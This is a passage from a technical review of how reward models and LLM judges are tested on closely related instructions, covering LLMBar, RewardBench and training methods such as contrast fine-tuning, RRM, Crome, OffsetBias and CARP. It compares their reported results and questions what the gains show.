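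The two more successful methods have the judge prepare before it sees either answer. In one, the judge reads the instruction and writes up to three questions that a good answer should satisfy. For a request for three health tips, GPT-4's first question was whether the output provides exactly three. In the other, the judge answers the instruction itself and uses the result as a reference. For example, a judge that has already calculated a surface area of 96 can compare that number with both answers, whereas one that reasons after reading the polished explanation may end up justifying it.

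An additional test on two-digit addition partly supports this account. In base 9, GPT-4 scored 21.3% with the rules, 22.2% with the rules and chain of thought, and 93.5% with the combined prompt. In base 10, chain of thought raised accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3%, and the combined prompt reached 94.4%. How much a brief explanation helped therefore depended on the task, even for the same judge. The results may not carry over to later models trained to reason at length.

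A reference answer also helped Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model built to rate responses. Its accuracy on the Neighbor items rose from 45.5% to 54.9% with GPT-4's answer as a reference.

### Why scores for the same model differ

The same GPT-4 model scores between 64.2% and 85.4% on the Neighbor subset, depending on the prompt. Two accurate reports can therefore differ by 20 points if they use different prompts.

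Scores can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. With the same plain prompt, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 26.9% on Neighbor, while the June version scored 17.9%. The combined prompt narrowed the gap to about 3 points (41.0% and 38.1%).

When a judge rates each answer separately instead of comparing the two, its accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. With the plain prompt, its accuracy was 63.8%, almost the same as in direct comparison. But GPT-4 gave both answers the same rating on 43 of the 134 items, and each tie counted as half correct. It rated the right answer higher on only 64 items, so its accuracy would have been 47.8% if ties had counted as errors. ChatGPT tied even more often, on 53.7% of the Neighbor items.

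An overall LLMBar score also depends on which subsets it includes and how they are weighted. Zeng and colleagues weight each subset equally. By that method, ChatGPT with the plain prompt averages 32.0% over the four adversarial subsets and 41.4% when Natural is included. Weighting every item equally instead gives about 27.7% and 40.0%.

### The Neighbor items in RewardBench

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues included all 419 LLMBar items in RewardBench, where they and 37 difficult pairs from MT-Bench form the Chat Hard section. The Neighbor subset supplies 134 of the section's 456 items, or 29%. The overall RewardBench score averages five sections, with older preference test sets at half weight, so the Neighbor items determine only about 6.5% of it. A reward model that improved from 50% to 80% on Neighbor would gain about 2 points overall.

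The table gives accuracy on three parts of Chat Hard for nine of the more than 80 models that Lambert and colleagues evaluated. Some are chat models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), whose reward is computed from their own probabilities. The others are separate reward models.

| Model | Type | MT-Bench Hard | LLMBar Natural | LLMBar Neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | DPO | 67.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 |
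| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | DPO | 59.5 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| Tülu-2-DPO-13B | DPO | 70.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 86.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | reward model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 48.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | DPO | 83.8 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | reward model | 67.6 | 77.0 | 36.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | reward model | 91.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 |
| Starling-RM-7B | reward model | 78.4 | 80.0 | 31.3 |

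Starling-RM-34B has the highest score on MT-Bench Hard but is tied for the lowest score on Neighbor. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat has the highest Neighbor score but reaches only 57.3% on RewardBench's easier Chat section, where Starling-RM-34B gets 96.9%.

A preference for short answers could produce Qwen's pattern. In the LLMBar examples that Zeng and colleagues print, the shorter answer is usually right. In the Chat section, many preferred answers come from a much stronger chatbot than the rejected ones and are probably longer. The DPO reward adds up a term for every token in a response, so if these terms are negative on average, a longer response gets a lower reward. Running a scorer that always picks the shorter answer would test whether this preference explains Qwen's score. ArmoRM's results are harder to explain by length because it does fairly well on all three parts.

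Lambert and colleagues describe LLMBar's adversarial pairs as similar in style but slightly different in subject, for example because the same version of GPT-4 wrote both answers. That description doesn't fit the Neighbor subset, where the wrong answers come from stronger writers than the right ones. A reward model may therefore score low on Neighbor because it prefers polished answers, even if it can tell the two subjects apart.

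Larger models did not reliably score higher on Chat Hard. Tülu 2 rose from 56.1% at 7 billion parameters to 60.5% at 70 billion, but Qwen1.5-Chat fell from 69.1% at 7 billion to 66.0% at 72 billion.

Reward models' 2024 scores on the Neighbor subset range from 31.3% to 83.6%, so the subset clearly separated them. It also separated judges in 2023 better than other tests did. Zeng and colleagues found that strong and weak judges performed about equally well on three older collections of human preferences.

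A low score on the subset would still reveal a serious weakness, but the subset is much less useful for ranking strong judges. With the combined prompt, GPT-4 failed on 16 items in both orders and on 7 in one order, so a perfect judge would gain the equivalent of only 19.5 items over it. With 134 items, a score of 90% has a 95% interval of about 85 to 95%, and a score of 95% has one of about 91 to 99%. Small differences near the top may also reflect the few items on which human judges disagree. The items have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

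### Harder tests

Lambert and colleagues called the link between RewardBench scores and usefulness in RLHF a crucial next question. *RewardBench 2* (2025) examines this link using new, harder data, on which models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Its scores correlate strongly with how well reward models perform in two practical uses, picking the best of several answers and training a chatbot with PPO. This correlation is important because a benchmark can be difficult without measuring anything useful. But *RewardBench 2* covers several skills, so the 20-point drop doesn't show how well reward models distinguish similar instructions.

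RMGAP, the 2026 test with tailored prompts, is closer to a contrastive benchmark. A recent open reward model scored 70.0% on it, so closely related prompts were still difficult for that model.

Zeng and colleagues built another kind of contrastive item to supplement LLMBar. They took a weaker and a stronger answer to the same instruction and found a constraint on wording that only the weaker answer happened to meet. They then added it to the instruction and told the judge to prioritize it over quality, which made the weaker answer the correct one. On these items, GPT-4 scored 46.6% with the rules and 55.6% with the combined prompt, compared with 78.7% and 85.4% on Neighbor.

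This construction avoids most false negatives because a program can check whether an answer meets the constraint. It also keeps the attractive wrong answer that makes Neighbor difficult. But the instructions are artificial. Few users would ask for a response that sacrifices accuracy to satisfy a rule about wording, so a judge that fails on these instructions may still do well on ordinary requests.

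### Deleting or altering the question

Benchmark scores measure how often a reward model chooses correctly, but not how much it uses the instruction. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested instruction use more directly in four mathematical-reasoning reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They drew problems from five collections, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. In the main experiments, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Xu and colleagues scored each solution, altered the reward model's input, and measured the absolute change in the score.

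Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed them more than deleting the first half, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. The ranking of the solutions was also most stable when only the question was missing, whether there were 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions.

To see whether this affects a practical task, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers with 16 solutions per problem.

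| Collection | No selection | Selection with the question | Selection without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.7 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2 | 45.0 | 45.3 |
| Minerva Math | 37.5 | 38.6 | 37.1 |

Without the question, the reward model did slightly better on two collections and worse on the other two. The number of solutions also matters. With only four to choose from, average accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.2% with the question and to 65.3% without it, so removing the question halved the gain. These differences are small, and the table doesn't show that the question is useless.

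The experiment most like a contrastive benchmark kept the question's structure but replaced its numbers with random ones. The original solution then resembled a hard negative, such as the answer for a cube with side length 4 when the question gives 5. Replacing the numbers had a larger effect than any other change to the question, especially on GSM8K. The reward models therefore responded to conflicts between question and solution, although they did not need the question when nothing contradicted the solution.

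The absolute change doesn't show whether the score went up or down. To pass a contrastive test, a reward model must also rank the solution with the wrong numbers below a correct one. Random numbers can make a problem impossible to solve, which leaves no correct solution for comparison. Xu and colleagues' results therefore show sensitivity to the question but don't measure response consistency.

The best comparison for reward models trained on preferences is Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's 2026 experiment with swapped instructions. Responses scored higher with their own instruction than with another, but the gap was smaller when the two instructions were related. Recent reward models therefore use the instruction, but they distinguish between topics more reliably than between similar requests about the same topic.

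## Training on mined hard negatives

The LLaMA-7B reward models that scored close to chance on mined pairs had trained only on ordinary preference records. Shen and colleagues therefore mined pairs from each dataset's training split and added them to the training data. A mined pair is easy to write as a preference record. For the RAM question, "Random Access Memory" becomes the preferred response and "Read-Only Memory" the dispreferred one.

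### Contrast fine-tuning

The table gives each reward model's scores in per cent, before and after this extra training.

| Dataset | Ordinary test | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 67.3 → 67.9 | 50.1 → 60.9 | 48.2 → 58.4 |
| WMT | 78.0 → 79.3 | 56.4 → 67.0 | 48.4 → 64.5 |
| Twitter | 85.0 → 86.3 | 60.1 → 68.2 | 48.5 → 67.7 |
| RealSumm | 72.1 → 72.9 | 47.7 → 60.7 | 52.6 → 61.0 |
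| Average | 75.6 → 76.6 | 53.6 → 64.2 | 49.4 → 62.9 |

Response consistency rose by 8 to 13 points on every dataset, and accuracy on ordinary pairs also rose slightly. But the reward models still chose the wrong answer in more than a third of the mined pairs, while people without search engines got about one in six wrong.

Instruction consistency rose even more, although the ranking loss doesn't constrain score shifts that depend only on the instruction. Shen and colleagues don't say whether they also trained the models to compare instructions. They may not have needed to, because when both response comparisons are correct, the margin sum is positive, so at least one of the two instruction comparisons must also be correct.

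Shen and colleagues call these improvements "large (but unfair)". The training and test pairs come from the same datasets and have the same format, so a reward model can improve by learning whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers in that format. One possible rule is to choose the answer that shares more words with the instruction, which is correct in five of the six comparisons that the printed examples allow. A reward model that had learned only this rule would score higher on the benchmark without understanding instructions any better. Testing the fine-tuned models on LLMBar, or on mined pairs in which the wrong answer shares more words with the instruction, would distinguish better understanding from reliance on such a rule.

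It is also unclear whether the similarity of the mined pairs mattered, because the published comparison doesn't include a control reward model trained on the same number of randomly mismatched answers.

### The effect on a chatbot

Shen and colleagues then trained two chatbots to answer StackExchange questions. Both started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model. The researchers used PPO to train one against the standard reward model and the other against the contrast fine-tuned one. Human raters compared the chatbots' answers to 500 test questions and also judged each answer by itself. GPT-4 graded both chatbots on MT-Bench from 1 to 10.

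| Measure | Standard reward model | Contrast fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Acceptable | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Not acceptable | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The raters had no preference in the remaining 26.7% of comparisons. They accepted more of the second chatbot's answers but also rejected slightly more, because they were unsure less often. Each answer got 0%, 50% or 100% for relevance, usefulness and factuality. Of these three measures, only usefulness changed by a statistically significant amount. Three other raters with a background in computer science also preferred the second chatbot, by 43.2% to 31.8%.

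It is unclear how many comparisons the preference figures are based on. If each of 500 questions had received a single verdict, every share would be a multiple of 0.2%, but 31.1% isn't. The figures may average several raters' verdicts, or they could also come from 45 comparisons split 19, 14 and 12, which would give the same percentages. With 500 independent comparisons, the 11.1-point lead would have a 95% interval of about 4 to 18 points. With 45, the interval would be about −14 to 36 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

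Relevance had little room to rise because most answers were already on topic. Usefulness, defined here as being a useful and direct answer, is closer to what mined pairs test. Factuality stayed poor, at about 50%. In one printed example, a user asks for the value of $T(z) = (az+b)/(cz+d)$ at infinity, and neither chatbot gives the correct answer, $a/c$.

Length may explain part of the improvement. Shen and colleagues print both chatbots' responses to seven questions, and the standard chatbot's response is longer every time. Several of its responses continue with invented comments in the style of a StackExchange page. The raters could accept an answer only if it contained no redundant information, so a chatbot that stopped earlier had an advantage. Training on mined pairs could lead to shorter responses without making the reward model better at interpreting instructions. If each pair appears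 in both directions, every answer is preferred once and rejected once, so favoring long answers doesn't help the reward model on those pairs.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a less consistent reward model makes a chatbot more likely to give inaccurate or less useful responses. Their factuality scores don't support the claim about accuracy. The evidence about usefulness comes from one chatbot for each reward model, on one dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Reinforcement learning can give different results from one run to the next, and the two reward models differed in their training data as well as their consistency. The experiment would have been more convincing if they had also trained chatbots against reward models of intermediate consistency, which they already had from two other methods, ConvexDA and RewardFusion. The results are reasonable evidence that adding mined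 pairs helped this chatbot, but weak evidence that consistency was the reason.

### ConvexDA and RewardFusion

Neither of these methods uses mined pairs, which avoids training in the format of the test. ConvexDA changes the training data.

1. For each preference record, a program replaces words in the two responses with synonyms, producing five reworded versions.
2. SimCSE turns the responses into embeddings, and a standard technique (principal component analysis) reduces these to two dimensions.
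3. The program finds the convex hull of the points, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them.
4. One version at a corner of this shape replaces the original record. The corners are the most extreme rewordings, and the number of records stays the same.

RewardFusion leaves training alone and changes the scoring. To score a response, the program joins it to its instruction and looks for training examples whose SimCSE similarity to this text is above a threshold $\delta$. It then averages the reward model's scores for the text and for the examples it has found, weighted by similarity:

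$$R_{\text{fusion}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{x' \in X} \mathrm{sim}(x', x)\, R_\theta(x')}{\sum_{x' \in X} \mathrm{sim}(x', x)}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction with its response, and $X$ contains $x$ and the retrieved examples. If $x$ scores 2, and two examples with similarities of 0.96 and 0.97 score 4 and 3, the fused score is (2 + 3.84 + 2.91)/2.93, or about 3.0. The weights are nearly equal, so the score of the response being graded gets only about a third of the total weight.

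The threshold therefore matters. These results match the WMT reward model's other scores, and at a threshold of 1.00 the method has no effect.

| Threshold $\delta$ | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (%) | 52.2 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| Ordinary test (%) | 73.0 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 78.0 |

RewardFusion improved response consistency only at thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95. At lower thresholds it made the reward model worse, probably because the search brought in examples that were similar but not equivalent, a difficulty it shares with mining. For example, the RAM question followed by "Read-Only Memory" closely resembles the ROM question followed by the same answer, which deserves a high score. Averaging their scores would raise the wrong answer's score.

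Averaged over the four datasets, both methods brought small gains.

| Method | Ordinary test | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| RewardFusion | 75.9 | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| ConvexDA | 76.1 | 56.5 | 53.7 |
| Both | 76.2 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Contrast fine-tuning | 76.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 |

Two other tables in the paper list ConvexDA's response consistency as 55.6%. With either figure, the two methods together gained about a third as much as contrast fine-tuning. On the smaller language models, the combined gain was only 1.4 to 2.2 points.

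The gains at least do not come from matching formats, and human ratings give them some independent support. Two of the datasets include people's quality ratings for several responses to each instruction. With both methods in use, the rank correlation between these ratings and the reward scores rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.36 to 0.42 on the other.

In Shen and colleagues' measurements on WMT, training with ConvexDA took 1.8 times as long as training without any rewording, although they present the method as adding no training overhead. Training on all five versions took 1.89 times as long and gave almost the same response consistency (60.0% against 59.9%), so choosing a corner of the convex hull saved very little time.

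### Mismatched answers and ties

The rest of the dataset is a much simpler source of wrong answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that ordinary preference data don't show whether a response won because it fit the prompt or because of its style. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, always picking the longer response is 80% accurate.

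The method joins each record to two others chosen by shuffling the dataset. For example, the RAM question might be grouped with its own two answers, two recipes for tomato soup and two replies about flights. The method then assigns labels using two rules.

- Either of the prompt's own answers beats any answer from another record. This gives eight new comparisons. Even the dispreferred answer about RAM beats the preferred recipe, on the assumption that it is still an acceptable answer.
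- Two answers from other records tie, because neither fits the prompt. This gives six more comparisons.

The grader is a pairwise model based on Gemma-2-9b-it that estimates the probability that the first of two responses is better. The target is 1 if the first response wins, 0 if the second wins, and 0.5 for a tie. Most of the new comparisons are too easy to be useful for training, so Liu and colleagues ran a grader trained on the original data over half of them and kept those on which it missed the target by at least 0.2. This expanded the data from 700,000 records to 2.4 million. By that count, the original grader missed by at least 0.2 on about a third of the new comparisons, probably including many ties, which were absent from its training data.

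Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard, the section that contains LLMBar, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used both graders to choose training data for chatbots. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

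Responses written for another prompt, such as a recipe for soup, are very easy to reject, so it is surprising that training on them raised the Chat Hard score by 14 points. The most likely explanation is that they removed a bias toward long, polished responses. About 60% of the preferred responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones. In the new comparisons, long and well-written responses often lose because they belong to another prompt, which brought the lengths of preferred and rejected responses close to balance. Chat Hard has many attractive wrong answers, so a grader that gives less weight to polish will do better there even if it has learned nothing about telling similar instructions apart.

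Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a more targeted method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, and rewrites existing answers so that one of these qualities gets better or worse. The grader should prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. As in RRM, a filter keeps the examples on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong. The loss has one term for preferences and one for ties:

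$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two responses' scores, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to ties (1 in the experiments). A tie adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2 points, so training pushes the scores together. The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the second term, evidently by mistake, since that would push them apart.

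Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench with a pairwise grader based on Gemma-2-9B-IT, compared with 82.5% for Srivastava and colleagues' version of RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of its lead over RRM comes from the safety and reasoning sections. On Chat Hard, Crome beat RRM in three of six comparisons and lost the other three, so Crome's rewriting was not clearly better than RRM's shuffling of the dataset for the kind of error that LLMBar tests.

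The two papers' results on ties seem to conflict. Leaving ties out of RRM made almost no difference, lowering the chatbot's win rate from 52.5% to 51.7% and raising its MT-Bench score from 8.31 to 8.44. In Crome, every version with some form of tie did better than the version without. This may be because RRM's training data still includes thousands of fluent answers that lose because they don't fit the prompt, while Crome's data without ties never pairs an answer with the wrong question.

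### Off-topic answers from a stronger writer

OffsetBias, by Park and colleagues, uses wrong answers that are much closer to the right ones. GPT-4 writes an instruction similar to the original, answers it, and checks that the two instructions require different things. That answer serves as the wrong answer to the original instruction, and a weaker model or the original dataset supplies the right one. The dataset has 3,062 examples made this way. In another 5,442, the wrong answer responds to the original instruction but contains a deliberate error, such as a false fact or an omission.

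They added these examples to 268,000 ordinary preference records, increasing the total by about 3%, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on the combined set as a judge that writes its verdict as text. Compared with training on the ordinary records alone, this raised accuracy on LLMBar's Neighbor subset from 64.2% to 81.0%. On GPTInst, where GPT-4 also wrote the similar instructions, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 91.8%.

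To see which examples were responsible, Park and colleagues removed each kind in turn.

| Training data | LLMBar | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 69.1 | 76.2 |
| With all of OffsetBias | 81.4 | 80.5 |
| Without off-topic answers | 67.2 | 80.1 |
| Without planted errors | 77.6 | 77.1 |

The figures are accuracy in per cent over all items, and the MT-Bench column combines preferences from people and from GPT-4. The first row averages the published subset scores, weighted by size. Removing the off-topic answers eliminates the gain on LLMBar but lowers accuracy on MT-Bench by less than half a point. Park and colleagues made these answers with a method taken from GPTInst, and they attribute the drop on LLMBar to that method. As with contrast fine-tuning, a weakness of this result is that the largest gain is on the test that most resembles the training data.

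A judge could also learn a shortcut from these examples, which is to reject GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote nearly all the wrong answers and none of the right answers in the off-topic examples. In Neighbor, too, the wrong answer comes from the stronger writer. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset introduces a bias in the opposite direction and recommend it only as an addition to other data. A reward model trained with it improved from 65.1% to 80.7% on Chat Hard, but fell from 99.4% to 97.2% on the ordinary Chat section, where the more polished answer is usually right. Mined pairs can be used in both directions, so that each answer is right for one instruction and wrong for the other, which would remove this shortcut.

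### Changing the loss instead of the data

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* describes a method, CARP, that keeps the ordinary preference records and adds a measure of how well each response fits its prompt. A decoder tries to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from the response. The squared error of this reconstruction is the alignment score $s$, so a low score means a good fit. The loss for one record becomes

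$$L = -\log \sigma\big((R^+ - R^-) + k\,(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

where $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are their alignment scores, and $k$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose $k$ is 1, the preferred response has an error of 0.2 and the other has 0.7. The second term is then −0.5, so the reward model has to widen its own gap by half a point to reach the same loss. If the preferred response fits the prompt less well, a smaller gap is enough. The method switches the term off when the preferred response's error is much the larger, because a refusal of a harmful request looks off-topic to the decoder although it is the right answer.

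CARP raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, but the reason is unclear. The paper's argument assumes that preferred responses usually fit their prompts better, yet the decoder told preferred from dispreferred responses with near 50% accuracy. The decoder did recognise stylistic rewrites, so the gain may come from discouraging certain styles rather than from matching responses more closely to prompts.

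IOPO, the method by Zhang, Yu and colleagues that trains a chatbot on pairs of instructions, directly optimizes how well responses match their instructions. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(M)$, where $M$ is the margin sum, so a general preference for one answer or one instruction neither lowers nor raises it. In the earlier example with the two cube questions, a grader had response margins of −3 and 5. The margin sum is 2, so the loss is only 0.13, even though the grader wrongly picks the long explanation over "96". Two separate ranking losses for the same pair add up to 3.06, nearly all of it from that wrong choice. Training on $M$ teaches a model to use the instruction, while training on both response comparisons also teaches it to give the instruction more weight than polish.

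The next table lists the four methods that have RewardBench results. Each method started from a different baseline, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Chat Hard | All of RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | answers from random other prompts, and ties | 51.5 → 65.6 | 80.6 → 84.2 |
| OffsetBias | GPT-4's answers to similar prompts, and planted errors | 65.1 → 80.7 | 85.8 → 89.8 |
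| Crome | answers with one quality changed, and ties | 63.6 → 72.3 | 81.2 → 87.8 |
| CARP | a score for how well a response fits its prompt | not compared here | 83.2 → 86.8 |

### Hard pairs and wrong labels

RRM, OffsetBias and Crome all discard examples that are easy for an existing grader. Similarly, Blair and colleagues' sentence encoder improved far more from examples in which wording and opinion conflicted than from examples in which they changed together.

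Other work favours easier pairs. The preference data for RRM excludes pairs with similar quality scores because, as Liu and colleagues explain, they are more likely to be mislabelled. Qu and colleagues found that unfiltered hard negatives made their search model worse, and Pan and colleagues got better encoders from moderately difficult passages than from the hardest ones.

Label noise can explain much of this disagreement. The ranking loss responds to a record with a force of

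$$\left|\frac{dL}{d\Delta}\right| = \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. An easy record with a gap of 4 has a force of 0.02. A hard record with a gap of 0 has a force of 0.5. If the label is wrong and the reward model already scores the better response 3 points higher, $\Delta$ is −3 and the force is 0.95, so this one record pulls as hard as about 53 easy ones.

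Hard pairs therefore help as long as most of their labels are right. If a share $f$ of the records with a gap near zero have reversed labels, they counteract the correctly labeled ones, leaving a net force of $0.5(1-2f)$. This is 0.43 at 7% wrong labels, still far more than easy records provide, but it falls to 0.10 at 40% and zero at 50%.

Whether the rate is closer to 7% or to 40% depends on what makes the pair hard. Two responses to the same instruction are hard to rank when they are about equally good. Annotators often disagree about such pairs, so making them harder makes their labels less reliable. In a mined pair, the label depends on which instruction each answer belongs to, not on anyone's comparison of the answers. If the correct answer is "96", it is certain to be preferred to an explanation that belongs to the other instruction, however polished that explanation is. Mined labels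 become unreliable when the two instructions are so similar that either answer would do for both.

Qu and colleagues' experiment fits this account, because hard negatives helped once a stronger model had removed the probable false negatives. But the filter also made the negatives easier, so cleaner labels may not be the only reason they helped. Noise probably doesn't fully explain Pan and colleagues' result either, since they attribute it to encoders that couldn't yet tell the hardest passages from correct ones.

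The labels of mined pairs have to be checked before a filter keeps only the examples that a grader gets wrong. This filter is fairly safe in RRM because a random answer almost never suits the prompt. With mined pairs, the same filter would collect false negatives along with the useful examples.
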